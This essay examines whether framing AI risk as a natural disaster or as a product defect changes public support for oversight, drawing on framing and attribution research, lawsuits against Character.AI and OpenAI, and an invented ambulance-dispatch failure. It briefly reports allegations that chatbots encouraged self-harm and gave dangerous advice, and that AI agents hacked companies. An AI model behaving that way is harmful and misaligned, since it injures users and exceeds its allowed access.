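# How framing AI risk as a natural disaster or as a product defect shapes public support for oversight

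## The two framings and the kinds of oversight they could support

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare its dangers with those of hurricanes and pandemics, or with those of unsafe drugs and faulty cars. Natural-disaster framing describes AI risk as an outside force that people must prepare for. Product-defect framing describes it as a fault in something that a company designed, tested and sold. The risks range from chatbots that give dangerous medical advice to advanced systems that escape human control. The two framings suggest different answers about who could have prevented a harm, so the choice between them might change how much oversight the public supports. Oversight means any public check on AI developers, including testing, licensing, audits, incident reporting, liability and bans. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to one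 framing or the other and compared their views, so the evidence has to come from research on related questions.

### One accident, told twice

An invented example shows how few words need to change. Suppose that a company called Ostrell makes an AI system that dispatches ambulances, and that one night the system fails. One newspaper reports it like this:

> At 1 a.m. a wave of AI errors hit the city's ambulance service. Wrong addresses flooded the dispatch system, which Ostrell sells, and crews drove to the wrong streets. The disruption claimed four lives before it passed at 4 a.m., when staff switched to radio and paper maps.

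Another newspaper reports it like this:

> At 1 a.m. a defective AI product failed at the city's ambulance service. The dispatch system, which Ostrell sells, gave out wrong addresses, and crews drove to the wrong streets. The malfunction killed four people before it ended at 4 a.m., when staff switched to radio and paper maps.

Both versions give the same times, company, error and deaths. The storm version uses words from weather reports ("wave", "hit", "flooded", "passed" and "claimed"), while the product version uses words from recall notices ("defective", "product", "failed" and "malfunction"). The storm version mentions Ostrell only as an aside. Its readers may well ask why the ambulance service took three hours to fall back on radio, while readers of the product version are more likely to ask who tested the software.

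The word "defective" is awkward because it comes close to adding a fact. It implies that the product has a fault its maker might have found, whereas a wave of errors could have any cause. Anyone testing the two framings in an experiment would have to decide whether to keep the word, and removing it would also remove much of the difference between them.

### Emphasis, analogy and cause

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features weigh more in people's judgment than others. Scholars do not agree on a single definition, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*, but many start from the communication scholar Robert Entman's in *Framing* (1993): to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. For Entman, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment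 and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. His example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed and condemned communist rebels, and recommended support for the other side. Entman also held that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes.

He illustrated the power of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. When the text said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, but only 22 percent chose the same programme over the same gamble when the text said that it would let 400 people die.

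In political arguments, speakers usually use an emphasis frame, which stresses one true consideration over another. Entman cites survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

An analogy has the form "AI is like X". Maas's review *AI is Like…* collects 55 of them, including a black box, a parrot, a weapon and the new electricity. Strictly, a metaphor only implies a likeness between unlike things, while an analogy also uses the likeness to explain or predict something. Maas treats the two as more or less interchangeable because people process them in similar ways. An analogy may bring in features the speaker doesn't want. Comparing AI to cars brings to mind crash tests and recalls, but also careless drivers.

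A causal account states who or what produced the harm, such as "Ostrell skipped a test" or "an unusual pattern of calls confused the software." Political scientists call these accounts causal stories, and psychologists study them in attribution theory.

Emphasis, analogy and causal account often appear together, but they don't have to. A campaigner can compare AI to a hurricane only to argue for emergency planning, while believing that companies created the danger. A company can call its AI a product and still blame an accident on the customer. A finding about one may therefore not hold for another. For example, an experiment that changes only the analogy does not show what would happen if people also changed their minds about the cause.

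### Did people cause it, and can people prevent it?

A hurricane seems to earn a "no" on both counts. People do not make the storm, although a warming climate can strengthen it, and they cannot turn it back. The harm is another matter. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on a disaster-reduction website, gives the standard formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is the storm, exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Risk is the product of the three, so moving half the residents out of the flood zone halves the risk even if the storm is just as strong. Making the remaining homes half as easy to damage halves it again. A person may therefore give different answers about whether a hurricane can be prevented and whether its damage can be. Researchers use the term perceived controllability for how much people think a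 harm can be prevented or limited, and by whom.

Blame is the judgment that a person or organisation caused a harm and should have acted otherwise. People can easily blame a company for a faulty product, because the company made it and could have looked for the fault before selling it. People can assign blame for a hurricane's harm too, but usually for what officials did before and after the storm.

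Pandemics are a mixed case. A virus can pass from animals to people without anyone intending it, but farming and the wildlife trade bring the animals close, and a laboratory accident can also start an outbreak. Travel, crowding and the speed of the government's response then help determine how many people die. Health authorities can sometimes contain an outbreak early, and vaccines can limit one that spreads. The *Definition* of a hazard from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) includes a "socionatural" category that suits this mixture, alongside natural and anthropogenic (human-made) origins. Someone who compares AI to a pandemic may therefore mean a danger that arises on its own or one that a careless laboratory let out, and listeners may not pick the meaning the speaker intended.

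Disaster language can also cover human-made hazards. UNDRR's *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025) announces a guide to 282 hazards, including cyberattacks, earthquakes and pandemics. People make AI systems, so the natural-disaster framing cannot be literally true of their origin. It more plausibly describes people's lack of control, since a small hospital or a poor country has about as little say over the next AI model as over the weather.

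### Four forms of oversight

Preparedness and relief limit the damage once something has gone wrong. For example, a hospital might keep a manual fallback, a city might practice operating without its dispatch software, and a public fund might pay the families of people who died. Most of these duties fall on governments and the people at risk. The developer doesn't have to change anything unless the law requires it to report incidents or pay into the fund. A message could therefore increase public support for preparing for AI accidents without changing support for checks on AI companies.

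Under testing and licensing, a regulator or an independent auditor examines the system before release, and the company may not sell it until it passes, as with a new medicine. Liability applies after the harm, when the families sue Ostrell, and the prospect of paying damages gives other companies a reason to take care. A lawsuit needs a defendant, so an explanation of the harm that identifies one has an advantage here. Bans and pauses stop a particular use of AI or a whole line of development, and they fit neither framing neatly. Governments do ban dangerous products, but usually one model at a time. Natural disasters can't be banned, but a person who expects a catastrophe may well want AI development to stop.

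Maas argues that calling AI a source of "black swans" (rare, unforeseen disasters) draws policymakers towards preparedness and risk regulation, while calling it a product suggests that existing product-safety law is enough. He thinks that law may fit AI poorly because it can miss risks that arise during development and deals badly with damage to fundamental rights that isn't a consumer harm. These are a legal scholar's judgments about how the comparisons influence policymakers, and what the public concludes from them is an empirical question.

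There is evidence that a single message can move support for two policies in opposite directions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI adoption. Wanting politicians to act also doesn't always translate into support for a particular policy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a pessimistic political statement about AI, automation and jobs. That statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64 percent. But support for regulation rose only slightly,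 and by similar amounts whether the statement people read was pessimistic, balanced or optimistic. A study that measured only agreement that "government should do something about AI" could miss both patterns.

### How to read the experiments and the surveys

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to read different texts and then compares their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, earlier worry about AI and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

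In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read one of five randomly assigned packets of articles. Four packets described language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like terms ("how they think") or mechanical ones ("the mechanisms behind them"). The fifth warned of catastrophe, to check whether reading a text in a single sitting could change opinions at all. Among the 815 people who passed a reading test, the warning shifted opinions, but the choice between human-like and mechanical wording made no substantial difference.

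Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SDs). An SD measures how spread out the answers are, and the size of an effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. If support for licensing AI averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20, a message that raises the average to 64 has an effect of 0.2 SDs, and one that raises it to 70 has an effect of 0.5 SDs. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 SDs means that the average person who saw the message is more supportive than about 69 percent of the comparison group.

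Messages can raise support less when it is already near the top of the scale, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Competing frames also weaken their influence. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes, but small effects in the more realistic studies where people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour. People who follow the news about AI will probably see its risks framed both as a natural disaster and as a product defect, so the small effects are the safer estimate.

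Ordinary surveys have a different weakness, which is that they cannot show whether a message that worries people would win support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) likewise uses perceived risk, along with trust, to predict Americans' support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. But neither study assigned levels of worry to its respondents. A person who distrusts large companies may both fear AI and favour regulation for that reason, and a person who already wants AI regulated may come to see it as riskier. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also contained an experiment, but it randomised the design of the regulation. Respondents chose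 between pairs of proposals, and proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. This shows which designs people prefer, but not whether a change in worry would change that preference.

A message that changes how people feel about a risk may not change what they want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives after a policy failure, and compared them with people who read an expert's story on the same topic. One experiment concerned cuts to science funding and the other a cyberattack on satellites. The exercise made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both, 0.36 and 0.38 SDs, but support for the relevant policies rose by 0.16 SDs in the science experiment and 0.54 in the satellite one. The researchers had changed their policy questions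 between the two experiments, which may account for part of the gap. People who felt closer to the risk also supported the policies more, but the researchers did not treat this as proof that the feeling caused the support, because they had randomised the writing exercise and not the feeling.

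## Theory: how the perceived cause of a harm affects blame and policy

### From fate to human agency

People put up with many bad conditions because they think nobody caused them. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) that such a condition becomes a political problem once people attribute it to human action. Political actors therefore fight over causes. Those who want a new policy argue that human action caused the harm, while those the policy would burden have a reason to attribute it to fate. Each side's causal story also implies who should pay for the damage and who should fix the problem.

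Stone sorted causal stories by whether the action behind the harm was purposeful and whether anyone intended its consequences. The last column of the table applies her four types to the invented ambulance failure.

| Type of cause | Action | Consequences | A possible account of Ostrell's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | A freak pattern of calls confused the software |
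| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | The software skipped address checks to save time, as Ostrell had programmed it to |
| Intentional | Purposeful | Intended | Ostrell knew about the fault and sold the system anyway |
| Inadvertent | Purposeful | Unintended | Ostrell wanted faster dispatch and did not foresee the wrong addresses |

Natural-disaster framing implies an accidental cause. *Developing Causal Stories*, part of an open textbook on public administration, gives hurricanes, fires and floods as examples of this type. Product-defect framing usually suggests an inadvertent cause, since the company meant to sell something that worked. But if the company knew about the fault, the cause becomes intentional. The textbook's example is cigarette manufacturers who kept selling tobacco after they had evidence that it was harmful. Calling AI a defective product therefore leaves open how badly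 the company behaved.

Stone's later wording of the mechanical type covers things without a will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". This seems to describe AI well when a model does what its developers intended. But developers often cannot predict what training will produce, and a model that does something they never wanted was not trained to produce that consequence. One speaker could call its behaviour an accident and another could call it negligence, without either distorting the facts much.

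A single event can also have several causes. In 2018, Hawaii sent residents and tourists a false warning of an incoming missile. Human error set off the alert, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. The cause that an account emphasized therefore depended on whether it focused on the alert or the delay.

### From controllability to anger or sympathy

Stone described what political actors attempt. Whether their audience goes along with them is a question for attribution theory. As the psychologist Bernard Weiner (2018) sets the theory out, a bad and unexpected event makes people look for its cause, and their reaction then depends on a few properties that all causes share. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person concerned. Stability is whether it lasts. Controllability, which matters most for blame, is whether somebody could have made things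 turn out otherwise. The full sequence is:

Harm → perceived cause → controllability → responsibility → anger or sympathy → punishment or help

Suppose a reader of the Ostrell story decides that the company's engineers skipped a test they could have run, so the reader holds the company responsible, feels angry and wants it punished. Another reader, who decides that no test would have found the fault, has less reason to be angry and may even feel sorry for the company. People usually hold a company responsible for a harm if they think it could have controlled its cause, but not always. Someone might accept that Ostrell could have delayed the launch and still excuse the company because the city's old system was failing and people were dying.

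Who controls the cause also matters. Weiner's example is a student who fails because of noise that the roommates can control but the student cannot. A city that buys dispatch software is in roughly the student's position. Readers of the storm version may conclude that the city could not have prevented the errors, and not consider whether Ostrell could have.

Reisenzein (2014) wrote that Weiner's theory has probably been tested more than any other theory that traces emotions to beliefs. Rudolph, Roesch and colleagues, including Weiner, pooled 64 studies with more than 12,000 participants (2004). They found that judgments of responsibility shape anger and sympathy, which in turn shape helping and aggression.

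For helping, Weiner gives the strength of each link in 39 studies, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 a perfect one. When people thought that someone could have controlled the cause of their own need, they felt more anger (0.52) and less sympathy (−0.48). Sympathy went with more help (0.39), while anger reduced help only slightly (−0.09). Multiplying the links along each route gives:

- through sympathy: −0.48 × 0.39 = −0.19
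- through anger: 0.52 × −0.09 = −0.05

About four-fifths of the link between perceived control and helping therefore ran through sympathy. These numbers don't carry straight over to AI, because they concern whether people in need brought the need on themselves, and neither version of the Ostrell story suggests that the four people who died were responsible for what happened to them. Sympathy for the victims should be high in both versions, and it should favour relief for their families. The framing could change anger at the company. The −0.09 is little evidence of that effect, because it measures whether anger stops people from helping, and a reader who is angry with Ostrell wants to punish it. The links between emotion and helping are also correlations, so something else may explain part of them.

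Critics have called attribution theory common sense, or "grandmother psychology". Weiner partly agrees. A student who skipped class to go to the beach knows to tell the teacher that a grandmother died, because teachers are less angry when the cause was uncontrollable. A company whose product failed can likewise describe the failure as if it were a natural disaster. But the excuse works only if listeners believe it, and those who know why companies use it may discount it.

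### Which crises people hold organisations responsible for

Timothy Coombs, a communication scholar, applied attribution theory to organisations in crisis. His situational crisis communication theory puts natural disasters and faulty products on the same scale of responsibility. Coombs treats the type of crisis as a frame. Audiences assign responsibility according to whether a speaker stresses an outside force, a technical fault or human carelessness.

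The bottom of his scale covers crises in which the organisation looks like a victim, such as natural disasters and tampering by outsiders. The middle covers accidents that the organisation did not intend or could not control, including cases where a technical error makes a product harmful. The top covers preventable crises, which include both deliberate misconduct and cases where a human error makes a product harmful.

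The data behind this ranking are fairly thin. In 2002 Coombs and his colleague Sherry Holladay used ratings from 130 undergraduates at two universities to sort 13 kinds of crisis into the three groups. The students did not appear to distinguish an organisation's control over a crisis from its blame for it. That fits Weiner's theory, in which control leads to blame, but it also means the study could not test whether one causes the other.

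There is much more evidence that being held responsible for a crisis damages an organisation's reputation. Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 studies and found a correlation of −0.54 between perceived responsibility and reputation. Statistically, perceived responsibility therefore accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in reputation. The correlation varied with the crisis scenario researchers chose, so the figure for AI may differ. The organisation's response to the crisis was more weakly correlated with reputation, at 0.23.

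Product-defect framing could put a company in the middle of the scale or at the top, depending on whether people see a technical or a human error. These are hard to tell apart with AI. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that no employee wrote, the advice looks like a technical error, but people at the company decided to release the chatbot. According to Coombs, an accident damages a company's reputation as much as a preventable crisis does if the company has a history of similar crises or of treating people badly.

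All of this research measures what people think of the organisation and whether they would still deal with it. A bad opinion of an organisation doesn't necessarily lead to support for regulation. Someone could think very badly of Ostrell and conclude only that the city should buy from a competitor.

Natural disasters do not always sit at the bottom of the scale either. In *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*, residents of a rural community rated how far various parties had caused the damage from an earthquake and how far each was to blame, both from 0 to 9. Nature was easily the main cause, with an average of 7.5, against 4.6 for building firms and 3.8 for the State. The blame ratings were much closer together:

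| | Cause | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Building firms | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| The State | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| The municipality | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Residents blamed the firms about as much as they blamed the earthquake. They seem to have reasoned that nature shook the ground but that builders and officials could have made the houses safer. This reasoning distinguishes a hazard from vulnerability to it, and it treats a product, the building, as part of the cause of harm in a natural disaster. After a real earthquake, however, people can inspect the collapsed houses, whereas comparing AI to an earthquake may not prompt anyone to think about the builders.

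### Opposite predictions for each framing

Each framing could plausibly raise or lower support for oversight, and the theories supply a mechanism for both.

If people accept the natural-disaster framing of AI harm, they should see the harm as less controllable, hold developers less responsible and feel less angry. Support for suing or licensing AI companies should then fall. Some people may even become fatalistic, deciding that no policy would help.

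Weiner traces hopelessness to causes that last, which suggests that fatalism depends on how permanent a danger seems rather than on lack of control. A man who is turned down for a date because the woman has flu can do nothing about the flu, but he can hope for next week. If she has married someone else, he has no such hope. A hurricane passes, so people who hear AI compared to one might feel helpless without feeling hopeless. A statement that AI will keep growing more powerful whatever anyone does describes a permanent condition, so it should be more discouraging. An experiment on natural-disaster framing could therefore produce hopelessness or not, depending on whether its text described a passing danger or a lasting one.

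The natural-disaster framing could instead increase support for oversight by making AI seem more dangerous. Hurricanes and pandemics kill many people at once, so the comparison may increase dread, the quality shared by hazards that people see as catastrophic, fatal and frightening. People also expect the state to protect them from dangers they cannot handle alone. The framing would most obviously raise support for emergency planning and relief, and perhaps some support for a ban. It could also raise support for rules on developers, since governments prepare for earthquakes partly through building codes. However, people tend to care more about a harm when other people caused it than when nature did, which is known as the outrage effect. The framing might therefore offset some of the added concern by making harm from AI seem like nobody's fault.

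There is also an equally simple argument that product-defect framing increases support for oversight. It identifies a company as the culprit, so people should blame the company more, become angry, and want rules that would stop it from doing the same thing again.

Framing AI risk as a product defect may make the danger look ordinary, because most people have returned a faulty product and got their money back. It may also suggest that refunds, recalls and lawsuits can deal with the danger. William Benoit, who studies how organisations repair their image, argues that an accusation threatens an organisation only if people both hold it responsible and find the act offensive. The product-defect framing could make people more likely to hold an AI company responsible but less likely to feel that anything terrible has happened. They might then favour liability, which uses existing courts, and see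 no need for a new licensing agency.

The effect of framing on support for oversight therefore depends largely on whether that support comes more from blame or from dread. This may well differ by policy. Blame seems more relevant to liability, and dread to a pause in AI development.

### How two real effects can look like none

If a framing changes blame and dread in opposite directions, the two changes can cancel out. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that researchers give one group an article with product-defect framing and another group a neutral article, and that the framing does two things:

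- It raises blame by 0.4 SDs, and each SD of blame adds 0.3 SDs of support for oversight. The effect through blame is 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.12 SDs.
- It lowers dread by 0.2 SDs, and each SD of dread adds 0.5 SDs of support. The effect through dread is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10 SDs.

The net effect is 0.12 − 0.10 = +0.02 SDs. If support has an SD of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, blame raises it by 2.4 points and dread lowers it by 2, so average support rises by 0.4 points.

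With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.09 SDs. The researchers would estimate an effect between −0.07 and +0.11 SDs and report that they had found none. They would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02 SDs. The original 2,000 participants would be more than enough to detect the changes in blame and dread if the researchers had asked about them. Without those questions, they cannot tell whether the framing had no effect or two opposing effects.

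Different policies could hide the effects in another way. Keep the same changes in blame and dread, but suppose that support for liability depends mostly on blame and support for a pause mostly on dread:

| Policy | Through blame | Through dread | Net effect (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for AI companies | 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.20 | −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 | +0.18 |
| A pause in AI development | 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.04 | −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12 | −0.08 |

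The framing raises support for one policy and lowers it for the other. A researcher who averaged the two effects would get +0.05 standard deviations and might conclude that framing hardly matters.

In a real study, random assignment would let researchers reliably estimate the changes in blame (0.4) and dread (−0.2), but not how much each adds to support, because those figures come from comparing people who differ in other ways too. Ashkinaze and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied the feeling that a risk is close. One remedy is to randomise blame separately, for instance by telling half the readers of each article that an inquiry found a skipped test. This would come nearer to isolating the effect of blame, although news of a skipped test might also frighten people.

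## Cases: how companies, campaigners, courts and lawmakers describe AI risk

Company heads, officials, campaigners and lawyers already use both framings, sometimes in the same document. Their statements are evidence of what the public hears about AI, but not of what it then believes, because nobody measured opinion before and after.

### Pandemics, nuclear war and tsunamis

The best-known comparison comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It urged the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.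 Journalists still refer to the statement, as in *Doomsday tech* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP published in Digital Journal.

The statement is a weaker example of natural-disaster framing than it first appears. The signatories compared how much attention AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war deserve, but did not explain how AI might cause extinction or who should prevent it. Governments build nuclear weapons on purpose, while a pandemic may begin with a virus that nobody made. Readers may therefore take the sentence as natural-disaster framing if they think of the pandemic, or as a warning about a dangerous technology if they think of the bomb. The press release's headline mentioned only nuclear war.

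*Today's AI Threat*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that likening AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposed nuclear winter as a better comparison, because AI already disrupts society through disinformation and fake media, and such disruptions can set off others. Nuclear winter resembles a natural disaster because it affects the climate, but people would have caused it.

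Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, came closer to pure natural-disaster framing at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. She warned that a "tsunami" was hitting the labour market and advised investing in skills and preparing communities, according to IANS's *A tsunami is hitting labour market with AI*. But she was talking about jobs, and product-defect framing would be hard to apply there, because an AI system that replaces a clerk is working as its maker intended. Speakers may thus choose a framing partly because of the harm they have in mind, so anyone who compares real-world audiences for the two kinds of message would also be comparing worries about jobs with worries about safety.

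Disaster language can accompany calls to control AI as well as advice to prepare for it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, titled his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* and argued in it for containing the technology through measures including audits and licences.

Comparisons to natural disasters may also be less common in expert debate than these examples suggest. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI has a non-exhaustive list of comparisons, which includes no storm, earthquake or pandemic. The nearest are the "black swan" and the "supernatural entity", which Maas associates with a force beyond human understanding or control. The list does include AI as a product, under ordinary information technology, a group Maas links with "business-as-usual". That label supports the suspicion that calling AI a product can make it sound tame.

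### What the law means by a defect

Suppose the families of the four people who died in the hypothetical ambulance failure sued Ostrell in the United States. They would have to show that its dispatch system had a defect. American law recognises three kinds of defect, though the details vary by state.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, as when one car leaves the factory without a brake bolt. The term rarely applies to software, because every customer receives the same copy. It might apply if a corrupted file reached only one city.

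A design defect affects every copy of a product because the flaw is in the plans. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its dangers against its benefits, and often want the families to identify a reasonable alternative design. Suppose an automatic address check would cost Ostrell $200,000 a year and would prevent a failure that does $8 million of harm. Without the check, the chance of that failure is 10 percent each year. The expected harm is 0.10 × $8 million = $800,000 a year, four times the cost of the check, so a court would probably find the design defective.

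Failure to warn covers dangers that the company knew or should have known about and did not disclose. Ostrell might have sold a reasonable system but never told the city that its addresses became unreliable on busy nights.

Product-defect claims often involve strict liability, so the families need not prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. Strict liability applies most fully to manufacturing defects. In disputes about design or warnings, the court usually has to ask what a reasonable company would have done, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. Even so, the law can make a company pay for a harm without the anger or moral judgment that, in attribution theory, comes before punishment, so a person could support strict liability for AI companies without blaming them.

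Ostrell might reply that the failure was an act of God. This defence applies when a natural event caused the harm and was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or guarded against it. Two British cases show how narrow the defence can be. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), exceptional rain burst the banks of a landowner's ornamental lakes, and the flood swept away four bridges. The court excused the landowner. In *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917), a town had altered a stream to make a children's paddling pool, and exceptional rain sent the water onto railway property. The House of Lords held the town liable, reasoning that anyone who replaces a natural channel must make sure the new one can carry the water, even in extraordinary rain.

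Ostrell could perhaps use the defence if lightning of unprecedented force destroyed its data centre. It could hardly do so for "a wave of AI errors", because its own software made the errors. Framing AI risk as a natural disaster therefore suggests an excuse that a court would probably reject, though the public may not reason as a court would.

### Chatbots in court

Families can use product-defect law only if software counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She argued that the company's app, Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, was defective and dangerous to its users. The company answered that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict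 Liability Law*. The defendants also described the chatbot's output as speech, which the US constitution protects.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*. On that reasoning, a missing age check could be a defect, but an opinion in a character's dialogue could not. Futurism quoted her as saying the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots).

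Garcia's supporters described the decision in broader terms. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from her lawyers' organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, identified the central issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. Conway had ruled on the app, and a developer could accept that an app is a product while denying that the model inside it is one. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

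Conway decided only that Garcia could pursue her case. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether Character.AI was defective, and a ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind other courts.

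State governments took up the argument. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes claims of negligence, deception and public nuisance as well as strict liability for a defective design and for failing to warn. The state argues for the design defect in three ways:

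- Ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence.
- ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits.
- OpenAI could have chosen a safer design.

Florida's examples of a safer design include carrying out the safety tests that OpenAI's own scientists recommended and keeping its safety research teams. These are things the company does, not features of the software. By calling them "design", the state brings the company's conduct into a claim that is formally about the product, so a juror who hears the claim will also learn a good deal about who is to blame.

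Florida also cites the company's own fears to show that the dangers outweigh the benefits. It argues that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity" and released it anyway. Altman had signed the 2023 statement. That warning sounded like concern about a pandemic when scientists and company heads made it together, but in a lawsuit against one of them it becomes an admission. The complaint's second paragraph also says that AI "has taken the world by storm", an idiom that doesn't imply Florida considers OpenAI blameless. Counting storm words in speeches and news articles would therefore be a poor way to measure natural-disaster framing.

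Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws.

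Deceiving customers is a separate wrong from selling a defective product, since a company can be honest about a dangerous product or lie about a fairly safe one. A lie told to parents gives people a stronger reason for anger than an unforeseen defect does, because the lie is intentional. People who read about these lawsuits and want OpenAI punished may be reacting to the alleged lie. Their anger would then be weak evidence of what product-defect framing does by itself.

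The states also accuse OpenAI of building agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that have hacked companies. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of such agents. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) makes the agents sound like living creatures. It still keeps the blame on OpenAI rather than its software, because it presents the company as their creator.

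OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted policies for the whole AI industry rather than for one company. This answer shifts attention from a fault in one product to a problem that all developers share, without making AI sound like a natural disaster.

Some of the officials who sued support AI development. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said that the United States must win the AI race but that companies could not deceive their customers in the process (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). The product-defect framing lets a politician attack an AI company and still support rapid AI development, which may be part of its appeal. For the same reason, it may do little for a campaign to pause AI.

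### Approval before release and compensation afterwards

People who compare AI to medicines usually want a regulator to act before anyone is harmed. "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate committee that AI systems should pass a similar safety review before wide release. Pollsters have since asked the public about the comparison.

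Approval and liability both treat AI as a product, but drug-style approval requires the company to show a regulator that its product is safe and effective, while a lawsuit requires the person suing to show that it was defective. Drugs are an imperfect comparison, because a medicine has stated uses that a clinical trial can test. People use the same chatbot to write code, settle arguments and ask about chest pains, and the developer may change it the following month. A regulator would have to decide which uses to test and how large a change should require a new approval.

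In the US Congress, the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. That classification would settle the question Conway had to answer in Garcia's case. Three months earlier, the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical information about those systems. She also treated AI as something companies make, but she wanted the professionals to bear more of the responsibility for harm. When Kansas sued OpenAI in October 2026, its attorney general, Kris Kobach, complained that Congress had been deliberating about AI for more than a year while people were being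 hurt.

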